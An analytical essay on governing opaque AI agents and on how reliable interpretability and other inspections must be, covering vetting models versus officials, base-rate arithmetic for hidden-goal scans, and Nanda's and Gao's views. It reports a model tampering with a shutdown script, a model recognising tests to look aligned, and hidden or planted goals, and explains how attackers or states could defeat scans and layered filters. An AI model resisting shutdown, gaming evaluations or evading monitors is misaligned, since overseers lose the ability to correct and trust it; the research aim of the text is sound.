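Zerilli and colleagues anticipated the objection that one algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They reply that some officials do too, and that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, so high stakes should bring high standards in both cases. By that rule, a model that serves every benefits office in a country should meet about the same standard as a supreme court. But a court publishes its rulings, and lawyers can challenge them before the next case, while a copied model can repeat a mistake in thousands of private letters that nobody compares.

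Separation of powers runs into the same difficulty. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) finds that common software for running teams of AI agents separates planning, execution and oversight only through instructions in the prompt, so a manipulated agent can act outside its role. Engineers can fix that by giving each agent different permissions, but that does not make copies of the same model independent. Törnberg therefore suggests drawing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. One advantage of copies is that a developer who finds a flaw can replace every hosted copy at once, while an anti-corruption office has to find corrupt officials one by one.

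### Punishment, reputation and the company behind the model

Zerilli and colleagues argued that machines do not need the threat of punishment because nothing can tempt them to misbehave. That was reasonable for the scoring programs they had in mind in 2019, but not for agents that developers train with rewards, as the break-in showed.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think punishment could work on such agents if the penalty got in the way of the agent's goal. But an agent can copy itself, merge with others or vanish, so a court may have no stable agent to punish. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, sign its actions with a secure digital certificate, and lose assets if it broke the law. Its AI managers would therefore want to share control only with AI systems that have the same goals.

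The proposal solves the simpler problem of tracing an action to a human owner. It is less convincing as a way to discipline the AI systems themselves, because the managers would have to identify other models' goals, which human auditors cannot reliably do now.

Reputation has a similar weakness, since an agent with a bad reputation can return as a new one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that new agents could inherit their creator's reputation, or start on probation if their operator has already been sanctioned. Either rule would put pressure on the people and companies behind the agents, who do have something to lose. Strict liability would do the same.

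Companies are also hard to see into, however, so a claimant who faces an opaque model usually faces an opaque organisation too. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats organisations that make decisions with algorithms as agents of the public who may serve themselves instead. These organisations often defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would let applicants game the system or competitors steal it. Cofone and Strandburg would not take this on trust, and propose looking at the pattern of errors, which an organisation can reveal without giving applicants or competitors much to exploit.

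Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 eligible claimants but wrongly approves only 10 of every 1,000 ineligible ones, an imbalance that helps its budget. Under one proposal, the office would then have to justify itself or disclose more, such as the main features of the training data. The method works on an opaque model because it examines only outcomes. However, it requires a sample of correctly judged cases, and it will miss a fault that appears once in a million decisions.

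An article on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, argues for keeping the ordinary human standard of explanation for official decisions. The agency then remains fully responsible for each decision, however it was made.

### Vetting an official and vetting a model

In some ways a model is much easier to investigate than a person. Its developer can copy it, return it to exactly the same starting point, test it thousands of times and examine its activations, none of which anyone can do to an official.

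Suppose a police force could appoint an official or use an AI model to control its register of informants and decide which officers may see a name. A leak could get an informant killed.

| Check | The official | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | Employers, courts and banks may hold years of evidence | The same weights may have handled millions of requests, but an updated model needs a new record |
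| Interview | A few conversations, which the official remembers | Thousands of versions, each from the same starting point |
| Staged bribe | One or two attempts at most | Thousands of attempts, though the model may recognise them as tests |
| Looking inside | Not possible | Possible, with unreliable tools |
| Second signature | A colleague | A person or an unrelated model |
| Penalty for a leak | Dismissal or prison | Nothing known to deter the model, though its operator can be made to pay |

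The staged bribes show the model's advantage best. If investigators staged 10,000 and the model never leaked a name, they could put its true leak rate below about 0.03%, as long as the tests resembled real approaches and the model did not recognise them as tests. They could never get such a figure for the official. Investigators could also rerun any suspicious answer with one detail changed, while an official asked twice would realise that something was wrong.

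Examining a model's internals adds less than it should, because today's interpretability tools are far from a reliable way to diagnose models. In April 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years. If the force relied on a scan of the model now, it would be using the weakest evidence in the table.

The official is also easier to trust because a corrupt official endangers only one force's informants. If 40 forces use the same model, a criminal who finds a prompt that makes it reveal an informant's name can try it on all 40 registers, possibly in one afternoon. Vetting the model for one force therefore has to account for the damage it could do across all 40.

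A sensible force would probably let the model search the register and flag odd requests, but have a person decide whether to release a name. It would restrict each request to one record and keep the log on a system the model cannot alter. Reid and colleagues count narrow permissions, separate duties and audit trails among the tools that organisations can extend from people to AI agents. Personal references and the threat of prison have no close equivalent for AI agents.

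### Where institutions can govern what they cannot read

Institutions can govern an opaque decision-maker, whether a person or an AI system, when they can confine it, check it independently, notice its mistakes in time and hold somebody accountable for them. Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right that opacity alone is a poor reason to ban an AI system. But a system of copied agents lacks some of these conditions unless people build them in, and it is reasonable to demand more transparency where they are missing.

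How many safeguards can be built depends on where the agents work. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. When one organisation runs every agent, it can set permissions and shut the whole system down. When several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own agents and depends on common rules. On the open internet there is no central authority, and an agent may deal with others whose owners nobody can identify. The human analogy is strongest in the first setting and very weak in the last, where nobody could enforce *Institutional AI*'s external rules.

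Even in the first setting, OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face and still learned of the attack late. An organisation can stop agents it owns, but only once it notices what they are doing. Törnberg argues against assuming that rules designed for people will work on AI agents, and proposes testing different rules on matched groups of agents, which governments cannot do with ministers.

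## How reliable must inspection be for each use?

A police force can accept fairly poor inspection of a model if it limits the model to one register and logs every request in a record the model cannot alter. A government deciding whether to trust a rival's model has no such safeguards, so an inspection tool that is good enough for the police could be nearly useless to the government.

### Who is trying to beat the inspector

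| Use | Who is trying to defeat the inspection | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Who must be convinced | What access the inspector has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden goals | Possibly the model itself | Every copy of a released model shares the goal | Weeks of delay, and staff who learn to ignore alarms | The developer's managers, and sometimes a regulator | Everything, including weights, training data and earlier versions |
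| Checking misuse safeguards | Outsiders who can try again and again | Someone gets dangerous help | Repairs to a sound safeguard, or a refusal to an honest user | The developer and government testers | Everything for the company, often only an account for outsiders |
| Verifying a treaty | The state that trained the model | A rival gains a secret advantage | An accusation against an honest state, which might end the treaty | A rival government | Probably a pass or fail result and little else |
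| Explaining a harm in court | Perhaps the company being sued | A victim goes unpaid and the fault remains | A blameless company pays | A judge or jury | Whatever the company saved and the court orders it to disclose |

The court case is the easiest in one respect, because it concerns a single event that has already happened, so an investigator can propose a cause and test it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described one such investigation to Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025. A model working on maths problems had interfered with a script that would have shut it down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it had interpreted its task as finishing the problems first. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance fell to zero, so they did not need to examine its activations.

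The other three uses usually require evidence that something is absent, such as a hidden goal, a working jailbreak or a forbidden capability, and absence is much harder to establish.

### Screening for a rare fault

Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden goal. A scan detects 90% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These figures are invented, and 90% is well above what published audits achieve on models trained to conceal their aims. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

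| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hidden goal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models have a hidden goal, so about 15% of alarms are correct. The scan is fairly accurate, but models without a hidden goal outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces most of the alarms. Of the 9,415 cleared models, 10 have a hidden goal, so a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to about 0.1%.

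A developer could use this scan if it treated an alarm as a reason to investigate. If every alarm stopped a release, about 85% of the stops would be mistakes, and managers would soon start overruling the scan. Clean results are more useful, but a company that released ten models a year that had passed the scan would still have about a 1% chance each year of releasing one with a hidden goal. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the model can do and what other safeguards are in place.

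The same scan would be much more useful in court. If other evidence already put the probability of a hidden goal at 50%, an alarm would raise it to about 95%, since flawed models set off the scan 18 times as often as sound ones. The claimant would still have to show that the goal caused the harm.

### A safeguard that faces 1,000 attempts

A scan of a new model happens a few times, while a safeguard against misuse has to work on every attempt. If it stops 99.9% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 gets through is

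$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

To keep that chance below 1%, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts. Limiting the number of attempts is usually easier. If the company closed accounts after 20 blocked requests, each account would have about a 2% chance of succeeding, and an attacker would need 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. How reliable the safeguard must be therefore depends on the company's account checks.

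Independence between questions can also help the defender. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten separate questions and makes 1,000 attempts at each. If the chance of getting each answer is 0.63, the chance of getting all ten is 0.63^10, or about 1%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the attacker no longer has to succeed separately on each question, so it is much more serious than a low average success rate would suggest.

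### A model that a state has prepared

Now suppose that a state trained the model and expected the scan, so detection falls from 90% to 30%, while the scan still wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Of 10,000 models, 9,475 pass, including 70 of the 100 with a hidden goal. The risk after a clean result is therefore 70/9,475, or about 0.74%, which is only about a quarter lower than the original 1%.

A treaty inspector would rarely start from 1%, however. If the inspector thinks that there is a 20% chance that the rival has cheated, a much higher risk remains after a clean result:

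| Chance of a hidden goal before the scan | After a clean result, 90% detection | After a clean result, 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

The inspector also doesn't know which column applies. Researchers measure detection rates on models prepared by small teams, so the rates are a poor guide to what a government could do. A government with a copy of the scanning tool could keep adjusting the model until it passed, and a clean result would then be meaningless.

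False alarms are a separate problem for a treaty. If inspectors scanned 20 compliant models a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false accusation a year. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but they would then miss more violations. This trade-off is another reason to expect treaties to rely on counting chips.

### Nanda's argument against high reliability

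The 90% scan in these examples does not exist for real models. Nanda argued in May 2025 that nobody should expect current research to produce anything much better for superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was answering a popular argument for interpretability, which holds that looking inside an AI is the only reliable check, because a deceptive AI can tell people what they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

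Nanda once believed this, but came to think that it applied a strict standard to black-box tests but not to interpretability. Interpretability tools explain only part of what a network does, and some of those explanations are wrong. Nobody knows the full correct explanation of a real model, so researchers have to measure their progress indirectly. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guessed that deception would be one of the cleaner mechanisms but was not sure. A capable enough AI might also learn to arrange its computation so that known tools could not read it.

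He was thinking of a very high standard, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he thought black-box methods would fall short of it too. He was also unsure of his forecast, because large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that people have not thought of.

Nanda still wanted companies to invest in interpretability as one of several defences. A probe that takes little compute could monitor all of a model's work and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detected something suspicious. Researchers could improve black-box tests by using a model's internals to make it treat a test as real. When a model did something strange, they could use interpretability to find possible explanations and test them with other methods. Nanda also thought that methods too weak for a superintelligence could be very useful on the systems that come before it.

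### Showing that nothing was missed

The hardest of Nanda's objections to answer is about the difficulty of proving a negative. One clear case of deception shows that a model deceives, but to show that it does not, an inspector has to know that no unexplained part of the network could produce deception. It is not clear how much of the network the inspector would have to explain, because nobody knows how few neurons a harmful mechanism needs. Google's largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Explaining 99% of them would leave about 13,000 unexplained, and explaining 99.99% would leave about 130.

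An explanation may be wrong even about the part of a model it covers. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of researchers who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, so the researchers seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that they had only added a new fact strong enough to override it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". An inspector who had certified that the original fact was gone would probably have been wrong, and the same mistake about dangerous biological knowledge would be much more serious.

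### Replies to Nanda

One reply is that researchers would not need to prove anything about the unexplained part of a model if they discarded it. If they could explain 99.9% of the model, they could run only that portion and avoid any deception in the rest. This is sound in principle, but the explained portion would have to work well enough to be useful. Today's explanations also include approximate numbers copied from the original network, which could bring unexplained behaviour with them.

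Another reply is that inspection may not need to be very reliable. If nearly aligned models tend to help people align their successors, while deceptive ones tend to preserve their own aims, developers would need to know only whether deception was common and rising or rare and falling, which even an unreliable tool might show. This might work for a model whose aims affect most of what it does, but it would not help with a narrow backdoor or a loyalty that a state had planted for use in a crisis.

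Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the original ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing messages, which gives a few clues at a time, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from today's.

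Gao points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained the models it explains from scratch to be easier to read, and Gao accepts that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures the field has devised.

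A critic in the discussion of Gao's essay objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering a single question with certainty is no easier, because the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Also, when a researcher removes one component, others may take over its work, so an important component can look unimportant. These seem to be sound objections to certainty, but a deeper explanation can still be better than a shallow one. A developer who can trace a fault to its cause is less likely to train the model to hide the symptom, and an explanation of the whole mechanism may be harder to fool than a probe.

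How reliable inspection must be also depends on who has to be convinced. A company's own researchers might act on a pattern in a model's activations, but a rival government or a jury probably would not unless the model also did something visibly wrong. For those audiences, interpretability may be most useful for showing investigators where to look for behaviour that anyone can recognise as wrong.

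### What has changed since May 2025

According to his profile at MATS, where he mentors researchers, Nanda had since mid-2024 grown more pessimistic about full understanding and more hopeful about practical uses of partial understanding. Wiblin wrote in his summary of the July 2025 interview that Nanda had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, Nanda and his team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now judge a method by whether it succeeds at a practical task, and they try the simplest method first.

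Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed a misleadingly good test result, even though the researchers understood very little of the model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so 8% may still be too low.

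The team also warns that success on a practical task can be misleading. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss lies told without one. The team had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data because people could read them, but they mostly did not.

Work in 2026 has weakened one of Nanda's reasons for doubt. If neurons are mostly readable even in models with trillions of parameters, as Cammarata argued in October, superposition may be a smaller obstacle than Nanda assumed, though inspectors would still need to prove a negative. Nanda thought Cammarata had used the word "readable" too loosely and did not consider the work a major update. Cammarata agrees it is not a full solution and, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models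 may be easier to understand*, says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Natural language autoencoders have let auditors find an aim planted in a model without access to its training data, but in at most 15% of attempts. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a blog post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The tool is therefore useful for finding leads, but a poor basis for concluding that a model has no hidden aims.

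Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks, has since moved in the same direction as Nanda's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the leading groups have therefore stopped organising their work around the kind of understanding that near-certain inspection would need.

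Lindsey gives another reason for the change. Interpretability has become more important partly because one of the alternatives, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting worse. Nanda thought this alternative was probably a better early investment than interpretability, though he called it fragile. Anthropic has now found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nanda's conclusion that neither approach gives high reliability still stands, but the black-box half of his portfolio is now weaker.

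### When a second method helps

The case for a portfolio depends on its methods making different mistakes. Nanda compares the methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If every method misses the same problem, adding more methods with that blind spot won't catch it.

Suppose three methods miss 40%, 50% and 60% of hidden goals. If their errors are independent, the share that all three miss is

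$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 12\%$$

If their errors are independent, three inspection methods can together catch 88% of unsafe models even though none catches more than 60% alone. But if the models that escape the best method also escape the other two, the three together catch only 60%. Real methods probably fall somewhere in between, so a second method can help without being fully independent, but multiplying the miss rates is valid only when the errors are independent.

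Inspection methods often don't miss independently, because some models are better at hiding than others. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models with a hidden goal can defeat every available method. Adding methods can then never reduce the misses below 20. If 1% of models have hidden goals, a model that passes every method would still have at least about a 0.2% chance of having one, which is higher than the risk the single 90% scan would leave.

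Methods can also share a weakness unintentionally. All behavioural tests fail together if the model can tell that it is being tested. Questioning a model and reading its written reasoning both rely on text the model controls. Two interpretability tools may read the same layer of the network, or pass their results to the same AI investigator, which may overlook the same clue twice. Searching the training data, reading activations and monitoring the model in real use have less in common. Pairing a probe with a text classifier improved Anthropic's misuse filters for the same reason.

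Combining methods also changes the number of false alarms. If an alarm from any of three independent methods counts, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound models, together they wrongly flag about 14%. A developer can instead run a second scan only on the models that the first one flagged. With the figures from the earlier example and independent errors, 81 flawed models and about 25 sound ones would be flagged twice, so about three-quarters of the models flagged twice would be flawed. However, 19 flawed models would be missed instead of 10.

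Researchers can measure whether two inspection methods make independent errors by running both on the same set of doctored models. If one method misses 40% and the other 50%, independent errors would leave about 20% that both miss. If 38% get past both, the second method has added almost nothing. The result might not hold against an opponent who knows both methods and can look for a model or a prompt that defeats them together.

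An attacker also benefits from knowing which safeguard blocked a request. Suppose two filters each let through one attempt in 100. If their errors are independent, about one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker with this information can find a way past the first filter in about 100 attempts, then reuse that method while finding a way past the second in about 100 more. If the two methods work together, the attacker needs about 200 attempts instead of 10,000. A company can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever filter blocked the request.
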